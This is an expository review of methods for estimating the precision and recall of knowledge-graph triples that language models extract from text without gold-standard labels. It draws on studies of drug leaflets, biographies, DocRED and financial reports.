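# Checking the reliability of facts that a language model extracts from text when no gold-standard labels exist

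## What an extracted fact is and what makes it correct

Information extraction turns free text into structured records that a program can query. People now usually do this by giving a large language model written instructions, and the output is often a set of triples, each stating one fact in the form (subject, relation, object). In *MEDAKA*, Sengupta, Selby and colleagues (2025) used a model to extract 466,359 relations, covering side effects, ingredients, dosage and similar topics, from about 13,000 drug leaflets from Ireland's medicines regulator. As is normal in this kind of work, nobody had already listed the facts in the leaflets, so there was no answer key to score the results against. People who want to know how far to trust such a collection have to define "accurate" and then estimate the collection's accuracy without an answer key.

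### One sentence, three kinds of prompt

Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *GENRES*, use an example short enough to check by eye. The source text, meaning the passage that the facts come from, is a single sentence. It begins "Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize in Physics" and ends "for her work on radioactivity with her husband, Pierre". The prompt is "Given a sentence, identify and list the relationships between entities within the text", plus a worked example to fix the format. The output is seven triples:

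- (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Physics)
- (Marie Curie, was awarded for, work on radioactivity)
- (Marie Curie, worked on, radioactivity)
- (Radioactivity, researched by, Marie Curie and Pierre)
- (Marie Curie, worked with, Pierre)
- (Pierre, is husband of, Marie Curie)
- (Marie Curie, is married to, Pierre)

A knowledge graph is a set of such triples, with the entities as nodes and the relations as labelled arrows between them. Here Marie Curie is the central node, with arrows to the prize, radioactivity and Pierre. Two other nodes, "work on radioactivity" and "Marie Curie and Pierre", cause trouble because a program will treat them as separate from radioactivity and Marie Curie unless someone merges them. A reader can find all seven triples in the sentence, but they contain fewer than seven distinct facts because the marriage appears twice.

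A different prompt gives a different graph, which is why it helps to use the word extractor for the model together with its prompt and settings. Jiang and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- **Closed extraction.** The user supplies the sentence, a pair of entities (Marie Curie and Pierre) and a fixed list of relations such as *member of*, *award won*, *work location* and *spouse*. The model only has to pick one, and picks *spouse*.
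- **Semi-open extraction.** The user supplies the list of relations and the permitted types of entity, and the model finds the entities itself. It returns three triples: Curie's spouse is Pierre, the award she won is the Nobel Prize, and she did "work on" Physics.
- **Open extraction.** There is no list, and the model returns as many triples as it can find, as in the seven above. *LLM-empowered knowledge graph construction* (2025), a survey, uses the name schema-free extraction.

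A schema, which many authors call an ontology, is the list of permitted relations and entity types, with rules for combining them. The semi-open output follows a schema, which makes it tidier but arguably also a little worse. It omits the prize's field, and "Physics" seems to come from the name of the prize, since in the sentence Curie works on radioactivity. Whether (Marie Curie, work on, Physics) is a mistake depends on how much inference one allows.

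### Supported, true, and in the right form

A "correct" triple may mean any of three things. A triple is supported if its content appears in the source text or clearly follows from it. It is true if it holds in the world. It conforms to the schema if the schema permits that relation between those types of entity. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) makes similar distinctions, treating grounding in the text and schema compliance separately, and adds a check for triples that contradict one another.

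The tests come apart easily. Suppose the schema permits only *member of*, *award won*, *work location*, *spouse* and *cast member*:

| Triple | Supported | True | Conforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Marie Curie, spouse, Pierre) | yes | yes | yes |
| (Marie Curie, award won, Nobel Prize in Chemistry) | no | yes | yes |
| (The Fake Movie, cast member, John Doe) | yes, by a different sentence | no | yes |
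| (Marie Curie, worked with, Pierre) | yes | yes | no |

Marie Curie did receive the chemistry prize, in 1911, according to the Nobel Prize website's page *Marie Curie*. The word "first" in the sentence implies that there was another prize, but nothing in it points to chemistry. An extractor that returns this triple has supplied the content from its training data, so the triple is hallucinated even though it is true. The judge prompt in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) also counts a fact as hallucinated if it holds only by outside knowledge. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) has a separate label for statements that depend on outside knowledge, and keeps "fabricated" for those that neither the document nor world knowledge supports. It also separates explicit from implicit support, though the border between them is hard to draw. For example, (Pierre,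 award won, Nobel Prize in Physics) is true, since the couple shared the 1903 prize, and many people would believe they had just read it, but the sentence describes Pierre only as sharing the work for which Marie won the prize.

*Text2KGBench* (Mihindukulasooriya, Tiwari and colleagues, 2023) includes 174 invented sentences, such as "John Doe starred in the movie The Fake Movie released in 2025". No model can have memorised these facts, so the sentences test whether an extractor follows the text it is given. Under the benchmark's rules, the extractor should treat the sentence as true, whatever the model learned in training. That is surely right for someone who wants a record of what a contract or a patient's notes contain, even where the document is wrong.

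Conformance has a weak and a strong version. Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues use the weak one, which counts a triple as conforming if its relation is on the list. The triple (diabetes, has_finding_site, urban area) passes because *has_finding_site* is a valid medical relation. *GraphMERT* (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives this triple as an example of an error, since a finding site has to be a part of the body. The strong version, in which the schema also has rules about entity types, would reject it.

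The definition of correctness can change a score substantially. Belova and colleagues had the model Qwen3-32B build a graph from diabetes papers, removed the triples that failed a check of form and meaning, and then asked the same model to judge whether to accept each remaining triple. It accepted 55.6% of the 221,632 triples when the text was the only evidence allowed, and 71.9% when the prompt also allowed general truths. Most or all of that 16-point difference comes from the definition. Judges are also noisy. On the graph before cleaning, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a lower score under the looser prompt (44.3% against 49.1%), apparently because it returned no verdict far more often.

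### Precision, recall and the missing denominator

Precision is the share of extracted triples that are correct. Recall is the share of the facts in the source text, within the scope of the task, that the extractor found. Suppose a reader lists five facts from the Curie sentence: she won the physics prize, she worked on radioactivity, she worked with Pierre, the prize was for that work, and Pierre was her husband. An extractor returns four triples, for the physics prize, the radioactivity, the marriage and the chemistry prize. The sentence supports the first three.

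- Precision = 3/4 = 75%
- Recall = 3/5 = 60%
- F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 67%

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower one when they are far apart. An extractor with perfect precision and 10% recall gets an F1 of 18%. "Correct" here means supported by the text. If it meant true, precision would be 4/4.

Precision and recall have the same numerator but different denominators. Precision divides by four, the number of triples in the output, so anyone can estimate it by sampling the output and checking each triple against its passage. Recall divides by five, a number we have only because someone read the sentence and listed its facts. Another reader might add a sixth fact, that Curie won more than one Nobel Prize, and recall would then drop to 50% with no change in the extractor.

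In practice, precision and recall differ mostly in the labour needed to measure them. For the drug leaflets, Sengupta and colleagues checked all 3,549 triples from 100 randomly chosen leaflets and found 3,427 correct, 88 partly correct and 34 wrong, a precision of 96.6%. To measure recall, they had to reread whole leaflets for missing relations. They did this for ten leaflets and found 79 of 619 relations missing, a recall of 87.2%. Ten leaflets out of 13,000 is weak evidence, and they give cost as the reason for checking so few.

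Other papers do not measure recall. *LKD-KGC* (2025) calls recall infeasible for its unlabelled documents and instead reports the number of true triples per document. This number can rank two extractors on the same documents, but it can't show how much either one missed, because twenty true triples might be nearly everything in a document or a third of it. *Analysing the Requirements for an Open Research Knowledge Graph* (2021) says that measuring completeness requires a collection, even a small one, that holds *all* the knowledge in scope, and that such collections are usually hard to get. A text at least has a finite scope. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) covers the harder case of recall against the real world, where a fact's absence from the database does not indicate that it is false.

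### Why there is usually no answer key

A gold standard is a set of triples that people have written or approved as the answer key for a text. The most obvious reason for not having one is the time it takes to make. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) needed 67.9 hours of expert work to annotate 35 documents. Seven financial filings, with 369 fields in the schema, took 56 of those hours, or eight hours each. *LINEAGE* (2026) estimates that labelling one kind of relation by hand takes three to ten minutes per research paper. At that rate, labelling all 112,996 papers in the collection would take 5,650 to 18,833 hours, or very roughly three to ten years of one person's working time.

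Labeling the text also requires expertise. For *A Domain-Specific Curated Benchmark for Entity and Document-Level Relation Extraction*, Martinelli, Marchesin and colleagues (2026) had seven experts and 40 trained master's students annotate abstracts about gut bacteria and the brain. Without software help, marking the entities alone took about half an hour per abstract. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts reached 0.89 on entities but only 0.43 on relations, and the students' agreement with the experts on relations was 0.17. The scoring was strict (the experts' text spans, labels and relations all had to match exactly), so 0.43 overstates the disagreement somewhat. Still, an answer key on which experts agree this loosely is a shaky gold standard, and the published keys also contain outright errors.

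New subject areas have no answer key because nobody has extracted facts from them before. Sengupta and colleagues found no reference graph for drug leaflets, and one of the collections in *LKD-KGC* is private documentation of a system that is barely covered on the internet.

Even when an answer key exists, it may be useless for open extraction. If the key has (Marie Curie, award won, Nobel Prize) and the extractor returns (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Physics), exact matching counts a miss. On medical abstracts about chemicals and diseases, Jiang and colleagues measured an F1 of 58.8% against the human key for closed extraction and 0.5% for open extraction. Yet a model judging the triples against the text rated 96.8% of the open ones as supported and only 64.4% of the closed ones. The same model had done the extracting, so the 96.8% may be too high. But leniency is unlikely to explain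 such a large gap between F1 and the judge's rating, and the near-zero F1 mostly reflects differences in wording.

### Filtering triples and estimating accuracy

Without gold-standard labels, people use other checks, either to filter the triples or to estimate how many are correct. Filtering means deciding whether to keep each triple, drop it, or send it to a person. An estimate is a single number for the whole set, such as "about 90% of these are right". *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows why the share of triples that pass the filter should not be reported as the estimate.

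Take their example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct items (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (its specificity). If θ is the true share of correct triples, the expected pass rate is 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ). For 1,000 triples that works out as follows:

| Correct triples before filtering | Correct ones kept | Incorrect ones kept | Pass rate | Precision after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
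| 900 | 810 | 30 | 84% | 96% |
| 750 | 675 | 75 | 75% | 90% |
| 500 | 450 | 150 | 60% | 75% |

The judge works well as a filter in every row, although it rejects a tenth of the correct triples. As an estimate of the extractor's accuracy, its pass rate is too low in the first row and too high in the last. It is right at 75% only because the two kinds of error cancel there. Checking more triples doesn't reduce this bias. The bias also makes bad extractors look better than they are, shrinking a true gap of 40 points between the first and last rows to 24. Anyone who knows the judge's two error rates can correct for the bias, but measuring those rates requires human labels.

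With schema checks, the gap between passing the check and being correct can be even larger. In one domain, Ferguson and colleagues found that 90% of the models' outputs were valid, meaning that a program could read them and they fitted the schema, but only 12.5% of the fields passed a comparison with the human answers. It is sensible to discard invalid output, but it would be wrong to report the 90% as accuracy.

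A check can also estimate the share of correct facts accurately but be bad at identifying which facts are wrong. Sengupta and colleagues gave their 3,549 hand-checked triples to a judge, which marked 3,439 as correct, while the human checkers had marked 3,427. They interpreted this as strong agreement, but similar totals don't show that the judge and the humans gave the same triples the same labels. The humans marked 34 triples as incorrect and the judge marked 24, so the judge gave at least ten of the 34 some other label. The totals would be the same if it had done so for all 34.

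## How models get facts wrong, as found by hand checking

Two sets of labels can have the same totals and still disagree about individual triples, so it helps to look at the mistakes. Several research groups have compared extracted triples with the source text by hand, or matched them by meaning to an answer key, and sorted the errors they found.

*Kastor* (Ringwald, Gandon et al., 2025) extracted people's names and dates from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. It used BART-base, a small language model trained for this one task, so the error rates may not carry over to a large prompted model, though the kinds of error probably do. *Automated Knowledge Graph Construction using Large Language Models and Sentence Complexity Modelling* (Anuyah, Kaushik et al., 2025) prompted general-purpose models to extract triples from lung-cancer abstracts and standard test sentences. *A Tale of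 Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma et al., 2026) built a research agent that searches the web in rounds, stores its findings as triples and then writes a report. *Exploring LLM To Extract Knowledge Graph From Academic Abstracts* (Yamamoto, Kabal et al.) compared extraction tools on three computer science abstracts.

### Seven kinds of error

| Error | Content of the text | Output | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
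| Wrong entity | Stephen Edward Smith, husband of Jean Ann Kennedy | birth name: Stephen Ann Kennedy | Ringwald and colleagues |
| Wrong relation | Peter Munk and Toronto, with nothing about founding | *place founded* | Jiang and colleagues |
| Reversed direction | Media misrepresentation results from legal barriers | misrepresentation *exacerbates* legal barriers | Shi and colleagues |
| Wrong date | Peter Woon, 1931 to May 2014 | 14 May 2014 | Ringwald and colleagues |
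| Partial value | Mariano Garchitorena y Chereau | Mariano Garchitorena | Ringwald and colleagues |
| Unsupported triple | Marguerite Kathryn Flecknoe, a voice actress, with no dates | birth year: 1944 | Ringwald and colleagues |
| Omitted fact | Renewable resources cause a critical issue | nothing, from any of four set-ups | Yamamoto and colleagues |

These kinds of error overlap. "Stephen Ann Kennedy" combines a husband's name with his wife's, and one could equally call it an invented value. A wrong relation can also be vague rather than false. One sentence describes Anju Dhillon as a Canadian Liberal politician, and Anuyah and colleagues' pipeline returned the relation *is* where the answer key had *member of political party*. A reader would probably accept that, but a program looking up party members would miss Dhillon.

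Some wrong triples consist entirely of words from the text, so a search for those words would miss the error. One abstract introduces a rapper as Jeremy Larroux, "better known as Laylow", and the extractor gave "Jeremy Larroux" as the alias. A search would also miss a reversed triple, since both ends and even the verb may be in the source. The invented birth year is much easier to catch because 1944 appears nowhere in the passage.

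### Causes with a test behind them

The best evidence is for errors caused by pressure to fill a slot. In *Kastor*, Ringwald and colleagues use records with seven slots: name, alias, birth name, and the date and year of both birth and death. They trained one version of the model only on people with complete records, meaning those with at least a name and a birth date or year. They trained another on a random sample in which 47% of the records were complete. Both versions used 1,200 training examples. On 600 other abstracts, the first version added an average of 198 wrong triples and the second an average of 27, over ten trained copies.

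The pattern of errors supports this. Whenever the first version filled the wrong set of slots, it produced a complete record, although only 29% of the correct records were complete. It had apparently learned to supply a birth date whether or not the text had one. The second version was more cautious overall. It omitted slightly more facts (160 against 144) and added fewer correct facts that the key lacked (28 against 95). An output format with a required birth-date field may well have the same effect on a prompted model as the first version's training data, but that is an extrapolation, because this experiment changed the training data and not a prompt.

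A fixed list of relations may create similar pressure. Jiang and colleagues blame the list for the *place founded* error. The prompt supplied Peter Munk, Toronto and a limited set of relations, and the model picked one that the text did not support. Their scores fit this explanation. On a set of newspaper passages, a model acting as checker found support for 84.0% of the triples from open extraction, 72.3% from closed extraction and only 33.7% from semi-open extraction. But the prompts also differ in other ways, since the closed one supplies the pair of entities and the semi-open one restricts the entity types. Some of the semi-open errors came from finding the entities, as when the model split "exodus of head offices" into "exodus" and "head offices". A cleaner test would add a "none of these" option and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

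Pronouns and long sentences have a more direct test. A medical abstract may introduce "a middle-aged woman" and, in the next sentence, report that "She underwent left lobectomy". An extractor that receives only the later sentence can do no better than a triple about "She". Anuyah and colleagues therefore replace pronouns and abbreviations with the names they stand for, split long sentences into simple ones, and only then extract. They removed these steps in turn on 23 articles for which people had written 398 triples, and graded the results by hand:

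| Set-up | Triples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps | 422 | 92.0% | 92.9% |
| No replacement of pronouns | 376 | 80.6% | 74.6% |
| No splitting of sentences | 208 | 74.6% | 46.2% |
| Neither step | 220 | 76.8% | 42.7% |

Unresolved pronouns lowered precision by 11 percentage points and recall by 18. Long sentences did more harm, mostly by causing the pipeline to miss facts. The third row looks slightly off. At 74.6% precision, 155 of the 208 extracted triples were correct, but 46.2% of the key is 184 triples, so some correct triples must have matched more than one entry. The effect is too large for this to matter much. It matters more that the pipeline extracts from one sentence at a time, which makes pronouns harder than they would be for a model given the whole document. The 23 articles also came from a collection in which experts had marked the references. If the pipeline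 used those markings, the gain from resolving pronouns is a best case, because the best open model scored an F1 of only 58% at resolving references itself.

Long sentences may also explain the omissions that Yamamoto and colleagues found. The key for one abstract, on the security of power grids, has 15 triples. Only one of them appeared in the output of all four set-ups, and three appeared in none. In those three, several interconnected loads, generators and renewable resources each *cause* a "critical issue". They look like items from a list in one sentence. Splitting should help with such a sentence, but nobody tried it on this abstract.

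Models can also learn to leave facts out when their training labels are incomplete. In *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction*, Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber (2024) deleted one triple from every training example that had at least two, leaving the sentences unchanged. This removed 28.1% of all triples. A relation extractor trained on the reduced set had a recall of 73.9%, against 93.0% for one trained on the original, while precision fell by less than two points. The paper uses "hallucination" for facts that are in the text but missing from the labels, which is nearly the reverse of the usual meaning. Conversely, after Ringwald and colleagues corrected their training records by hand, omissions fell from 160 to about 50, while wrong additions rose only from 27 to 33.

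### Causes that remain suggestions

When an extractor returns something that the text lacks, the model is usually suspected of remembering it from training. The 1944 birth year might be such a memory, or the model might have put a plausible year in a slot that usually holds one. Ringwald and colleagues classify it as a "factual hallucination", a label that covers both cases. Looking up the actress's real birth year would help, since a match would suggest memory. A proper test needs texts that contradict what the model has learned, or texts about invented people and films, like some of the sentences in *Text2KGBench*. None of the hand-checked studies here ran such a test.

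The model probably made up the day in "14 May 2014" because the date slot requires one and the text gives only a month. *Kastor* classes this separately as "abusive completion", in which the model takes part of a value from the text and makes up the rest. The versions trained on incomplete records produced more of these completions than wholly invented values.

The worked examples in a prompt could also mislead a model. If an example lists three facts from a sentence that holds six, the model may stop at three for every later sentence, much as a model trained on incomplete labels learns to leave facts out. It may also copy names or relations from the example. This seems likely enough to be worth checking, and searching the output for names that occur only in the prompt takes little effort. The available measurements concern the benefits of examples. Anuyah and colleagues, who did not measure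 copying, asked Llama 3 8B to break up compound sentences. Its output exactly matched the human version in 27% of cases with plain instructions, 28% with examples, 64% with instructions to reason step by step, and 98% with both.

The clearest example of failure on long input is Galactica, an older model with 30 billion parameters. It produced 8.5 triples per item on a set of single sentences but only 0.2 per document on medical abstracts, and its average on Wikipedia documents rounded to zero. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to its small context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). This is plausible, but they did not vary the length of a text while keeping its content the same. Current models have far larger windows, so they are more likely to miss a few facts from the middle or end of a document than to extract almost nothing.

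When a value is malformed, the model may still have read the text correctly. In *Kastor*, a program could read 99% of the records, but some of the values in them were malformed. A death on 7 October 2019 became "2019-october 2019", and the actress Mao Ichimichi became "Mao Ichimichi Mao". The tennis player Françoise Abanda became "Fran%C3%A7oise Abanda", with the ç encoded as it would be in a web address. The strict scoring rule counts the encoded name as an error, although a line of code would fix it.

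### Why the published error rates do not line up

The research agent had the lowest published error rate. Shi and colleagues examined all 6,014 triples that the agent had extracted at one early stage of its work on 100 research questions, and classed 2.4% as anomalous. In 1.48% of the triples (about 89), the evidence was related to the relation but did not directly state it. Another 0.65% (about 39) had no grounding in the evidence, and 0.27% (about 16) had a distorted direction or meaning.

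The paper says only "we analyzed", so the triples could have been judged by people, a model, or a model with people checking its work. The five human annotators mentioned elsewhere in the paper reviewed a model's scores for finished reports, not these triples. The 2.4% may therefore not be a hand count, and if a model did the judging, its own error rate could easily be as large as the rate it was measuring. The agent also extracts triples from a model's summary of each web page, which includes selected passages, rather than from the page itself. A triple that faithfully repeats a mistake in the summary would count as correct.

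The agent's later searches can repair some errors. The reversed triple about media misrepresentation changed to *results from* when new evidence came in, and only seven of the anomalous triples had guided a search before they were corrected. This is reassuring for the agent's reports, but less relevant to one-time extraction from a fixed set of documents, where no new evidence will arrive.

Next to this figure, the other studies look alarming or excellent depending on which number one picks:

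| Study | Material | What counts as wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 6,014 triples from web evidence | Not stated in the evidence, or distorted | 2.4% of triples |
| Anuyah and colleagues | 23 lung-cancer articles | Wrong according to human graders | 8.0% of triples |
| Yamamoto and colleagues | 3 computer science abstracts | No equivalent in the key | 18% to 86% of triples |
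| Ringwald and colleagues | 600 biographies, seven slots each | Absent from the text, or not exactly the expected value | 27 to 198 wrong additions |

Much of the spread in the rates comes from differences in the middle columns, so we can't conclude that the research agent is the most accurate extractor. If Shi and colleagues had accepted the loosely related triples, as a lenient checker might, their rate would be 0.9%. Yamamoto and colleagues count any triple without a counterpart in the key as wrong, even if the abstract states it. Their rates also vary widely with the text, and the precision of one tool, GT2KG, was 14% on one abstract and 82% on another.

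An error rate also doesn't count the facts an extractor missed. In the hand-graded comparison by Anuyah and colleagues, Google's NotebookLM made no errors in 67 triples but found only 17% of the facts in the answer key. ChatGPT 4.5 got one triple wrong out of 238 but missed 40% of the facts, apparently because it summarised. Judged by error rate alone, both would rank above the research agent.

Breakdowns by error type use yet another denominator, the total number of errors, so they don't measure how often the extractor was wrong. On Wikipedia-style test sentences, Anuyah and colleagues attribute 73% of errors to a mixture of spurious and missing triples, 11% to spurious triples alone, 9% to missing triples alone and 7% to the wrong type of relation. The mixed category is hard to interpret because a single badly worded triple can count as spurious while the triple it should have matched counts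 as missing. The shares in *Kastor* also leave out any mistake that the model and the answer key had in common, because the single annotator checked only triples where the two disagreed.

### Answer keys that are themselves incomplete

It might seem that a good answer key would settle all this. But the medical abstracts, where open extraction scored near zero against the key and 96.8% with the checker, were not a special case. On the newspaper passages, Jiang and colleagues measured a precision, recall and F1 of 0.0% for open extraction, against 84.0% with the checker. (Their tests date from 2024 and used GPT-3.5, a model that is now only of historical interest.)

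To allow for differences in wording, the researchers also compared triples by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and counted a key triple as found if an extracted triple was very close to it. By that looser test, open extraction recovered 53.4% of the newspaper key and 47.8% of the medical one. Open extraction returned 5.8 triples per newspaper item, but the key had only 1.4, so even if it had reproduced every key triple word for word, its precision could not have been much above 24%.

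The human-annotated keys also failed parts of the support check. Across six datasets, the checker found support for between 84.1% and 94.4% of their triples. The key for the newspaper set scored 84.1%, almost the same as open extraction. Some of the failures are clear errors in the key, which labels Barrick Gold, a mining company, as a person and records that it lived in Toronto. Others may be errors by the checker, which was also GPT-3.5, and the key's terse triples may be harder to verify than the wordier ones that models write. The researchers compared their scores with human preferences on 100 samples and got mostly the same ranking of models. This supports using the checker to rank extractors, but not treating 84.1% as the exact share of sound triples in the key.

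An answer key can omit many of the facts a document states, as it does in DocRED, a widely used collection of Wikipedia documents with triples. *Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Extraction* (Ilves, Barbu and Übi, 2026) attributes the gaps to how the triples were made, which was by projecting facts from Wikidata, a public database, onto the text. If Wikidata lacked a fact, the key usually lacked it too, even when the document stated it plainly. Another team later re-annotated 4,053 of the documents and published the result as Re-DocRED, which has 28 triples per document in its training portion and about 35 in its test portion, compared with about 12 in DocRED.

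Rogulsky and colleagues scored the same extractor, DREEAM trained on DocRED, against both keys:

| Key | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocRED | 67.5% | 59.8% | 63.4% |
| Re-DocRED | 94.9% | 29.6% | 45.1% |

Most of the change surely comes from the key, though some may come from the difference in size between the two test sets (1,000 documents and 500). Many of the triples counted as false under DocRED were true ones that its annotators had missed, so precision rises by 27 points. Recall halves because the fuller key includes many facts that the extractor never found. The scores in the first row therefore wrongly suggest that the extractor made a lot of things up and found most of the facts.

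### Four recent models on DocRED

Ilves and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral 7B on ten DocRED documents, chosen to vary in length and in the number of entities and triples. The prompt listed six permitted entity types and 96 relations. A program paired each extracted triple with the closest triple in the answer key, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation. A triple counted as a match only if both entities and the relation were correct.

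All four models found entities fairly well, with F1 scores from 74.1% for Mistral to 84.0% for GPT-5.1. The scores for whole triples were much lower:

| Model | Triple F1 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.2% |

Mistral missed 140 of the 149 triples in the key and produced 266 that were not in it. It also used relations outside the permitted list more often than the other three models, which rarely did so. GPT-5.1 had the best score for entities but barely half of Claude's score for triples. It may have chosen worse relations, or defensible ones that are not in the key.

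Run-to-run consistency was one of the measures the study set out to assess. The software can repeat a run with identical settings and compute the mean and spread of each document's F1 scores, but the paper doesn't report these results. Without them, the ranking at the top of the table is hard to interpret. There are so few triples that one more match would have raised Gemini to 40.0% and put it ahead of Claude.

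Three evaluators compared Gemini's output with the documents and the key. Of the 156 triples Gemini extracted, 60 matched the key and 96 did not. The evaluators found several reasons for the mismatches, many of which had little to do with misreading. For a document about a journalist, the key had just two triples, while Gemini found 15 more that the text explicitly supported, such as books written and awards received. In other cases, Gemini chose a different but valid label, such as *parent organization* where the key had *part of*.

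The answer key also contained triples that nobody could have extracted from the document. Some gave a person's nationality when the text did not indicate it, and others named the person who held an office at the time of annotation. Scoring against this key could reward a model for answering from memory and would penalize one that used only the text.

Ilves and colleagues conclude that the F1 score is a lower bound on the real quality of extraction. For precision that is roughly right, since valid extras can only push it up. It does not follow for F1. The fuller key *lowered* DREEAM's F1 by 18 points, because the extra facts that it had missed outweighed the extra ones it had got right. The same could be true of Gemini, and the evaluators did not report how many of the 96 unmatched triples were valid. Suppose that the ten documents hold 350 facts between them, about the average for Re-DocRED's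 test portion, and that the 60 matched triples are all sound:

| Valid triples among the 96 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (the journalist's document only) | 48% | 21% | 30% |
| All 96 | 100% | 45% | 62% |

On these assumptions, the published 39.3% would be correct if about 40 of the 96 were valid, too high if fewer were, and too low if more were.

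## Checking facts from financial reports against the source text

Even without an answer key, a program can compare each triple with its source passage and with the schema in the prompt. This takes very little compute, so it can cover a whole collection. In *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports*, Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues (2026) tried it on two company reports. The simplest version raised too many false alarms to be useful, and it is hard to tell how well the repaired version works.

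Researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick to extract facts from Volvo's 2024 annual report and the first 25% of the text of the 2022/23 report from Elekta, a medical technology company. They split both texts into chunks of five sentences, because models had often left out important facts when given whole pages. The chunks did not overlap, which avoids duplicate triples but means a chunk can begin with a sentence about something named only in the previous chunk. Each prompt contained one chunk, the schema and some generic worked examples.

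Each model used two kinds of schema. The researchers wrote one by hand from the Volvo report and used it for both companies. Gemini generated the other kind automatically, with a separate schema for each report. It started from an empty schema and went through the report chunk by chunk, adding entity types and relations to fit the text.

### What the measures count

Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues introduced the measures in *Text2KGBench* in 2023. Wesslund and colleagues illustrate them with a chunk that begins "Net cash was SEK 27.1 (27.5) bn" and continues with the main cause, investing activities. The example's schema permits two relations, *reports_metric* and *has_value*.

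| Measure | Formula | Triple that counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ontology conformance | triples with a permitted relation ÷ all triples | (Net cash, driven_by, investing activities) |
| Relation hallucination | 1 − ontology conformance | the same triple |
| Subject hallucination | triples whose subject has no match in the chunk ÷ all triples | (The Group, reports_metric, Net cash) |
| Object hallucination | triples whose object has no match in the chunk ÷ all triples | (Net cash, has_value, SEK 27.2 bn) |

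Only the SEK 27.2 bn triple is false. The relation "driven by" appears in the text but fails because it is not on the list. "The Group" is presumably the company that published the report. "Not found" would be a better name for these measures than "hallucination", but "hallucination" is now the common term. *TextMineX* (2025), which covers reports on landmine clearance, also counts a triple as hallucinated if its subject and object are not in the text or its relation is not in the schema.

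The original measures are slightly less strict than the KTH baseline, which requires the exact string to appear in the chunk. Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues reduce words to their stems before matching, so that "American" matches "America", and also accept an entity that appears among the schema's concepts.

### Why exact search flagged most of the subjects

For Gemini on the Volvo report with the handwritten schema, exact search failed to find 65.2% of the subjects and 22.5% of the objects. The researchers examined the failures by hand and found that the vast majority were false alarms. They then added a judge model that, when the search failed, checked whether the entity appeared in the chunk in different wording. This lowered the rates to 1.6% for subjects and 0.24% for objects.

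The examples in the two papers give an idea of what sets off a false alarm:

| Change by the extractor | In the text | In the triple |
|---|---|---|
| Names an unstated subject | Net cash was … | The Group |
| Joins words | EBIT margin | EBIT_margin |
| Drops the figure in brackets | 3.4 (4.9)% | 3.4% |
| Expands an acronym | NATO | North Atlantic Treaty Organization |

The second and third rows come from a single triple, (EBIT_margin, has_value, 3.4%), which Wesslund and colleagues give as an example of *correct* extraction. Read literally, their baseline would flag both its subject and its object. In the net cash example, the correct object, "SEK 27.1 bn", does not appear in the text as a continuous string because the bracketed figure interrupts it, so exact search would also reject the right amount along with the wrong one.

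Wesslund and colleagues think that most of the false alarms about subjects arose when the extractor replaced a pronoun or an unstated subject with a name. Objects are more often amounts and dates, which a model can copy. This explanation fits the gap between 65.2% and 22.5%, though the paper does not count how often each kind occurs. The paper is also inconsistent about whether "The Group" is a hallucinated subject. Its definitions classify it as one, but its explanation of the results treats supplying an implicit subject as legitimate. If such cases are common, the final rate for subjects depends heavily on how the judge classified them.

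A simple precaution is to run the search on triples that are known to be good. *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* (2025) did this with triples written by people. Its search allowed small spelling differences, measured in single-character edits, but the stricter of two settings still flagged 7.2% of the human triples because the annotators had changed the forms of words. The rate for Llama 3 8B, given worked examples, was 7.9%, which is hardly evidence that its triples were fabricated. Allowing spelling differences is a bad idea where numbers matter, though, because SEK 27.1 bn and SEK 27.2 bn differ by only one character.

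### Ten decisions by the judge

The drop from 65.2% to 1.6% depends almost entirely on the judge. The researchers checked ten randomly chosen decisions by the judge and agreed with all ten, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 100% for its accuracy. At 69%, the judge would be wrong on about 31% of the subjects it saw, or 20% of all subjects. If all those mistakes were approvals, the true rate of missing subjects would be about 22% rather than 1.6%.

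That reading is pessimistic, and the hand check of the flagged entities counts against it, although the paper gives no number for "the vast majority". Another problem with the sample is that the judge rejected only about 2% of the entities that reached it, so a random ten had roughly a four in five chance of containing no rejections. In that case, a judge that approved everything would have got the same perfect score. Sampling approvals and rejections separately, and adding some entities that were certainly absent from the chunk, would have been more informative.

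The paper does not name the judge model. It also does not give the number of triples, so 0.24% could mean two objects or twenty. Wesslund and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that the judge may be biased. They also note that subjects remained harder than objects after the correction, possibly because, they suggest, passive sentences force a model to guess who did something. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing active and passive versions of the same sentences.

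### False triples that pass

Even with a perfect judge, this method would not check whether the text connects the subject to the object in the way the triple does. The judge decided only whether an *entity* was present, and it saw only the entities that the search had missed.

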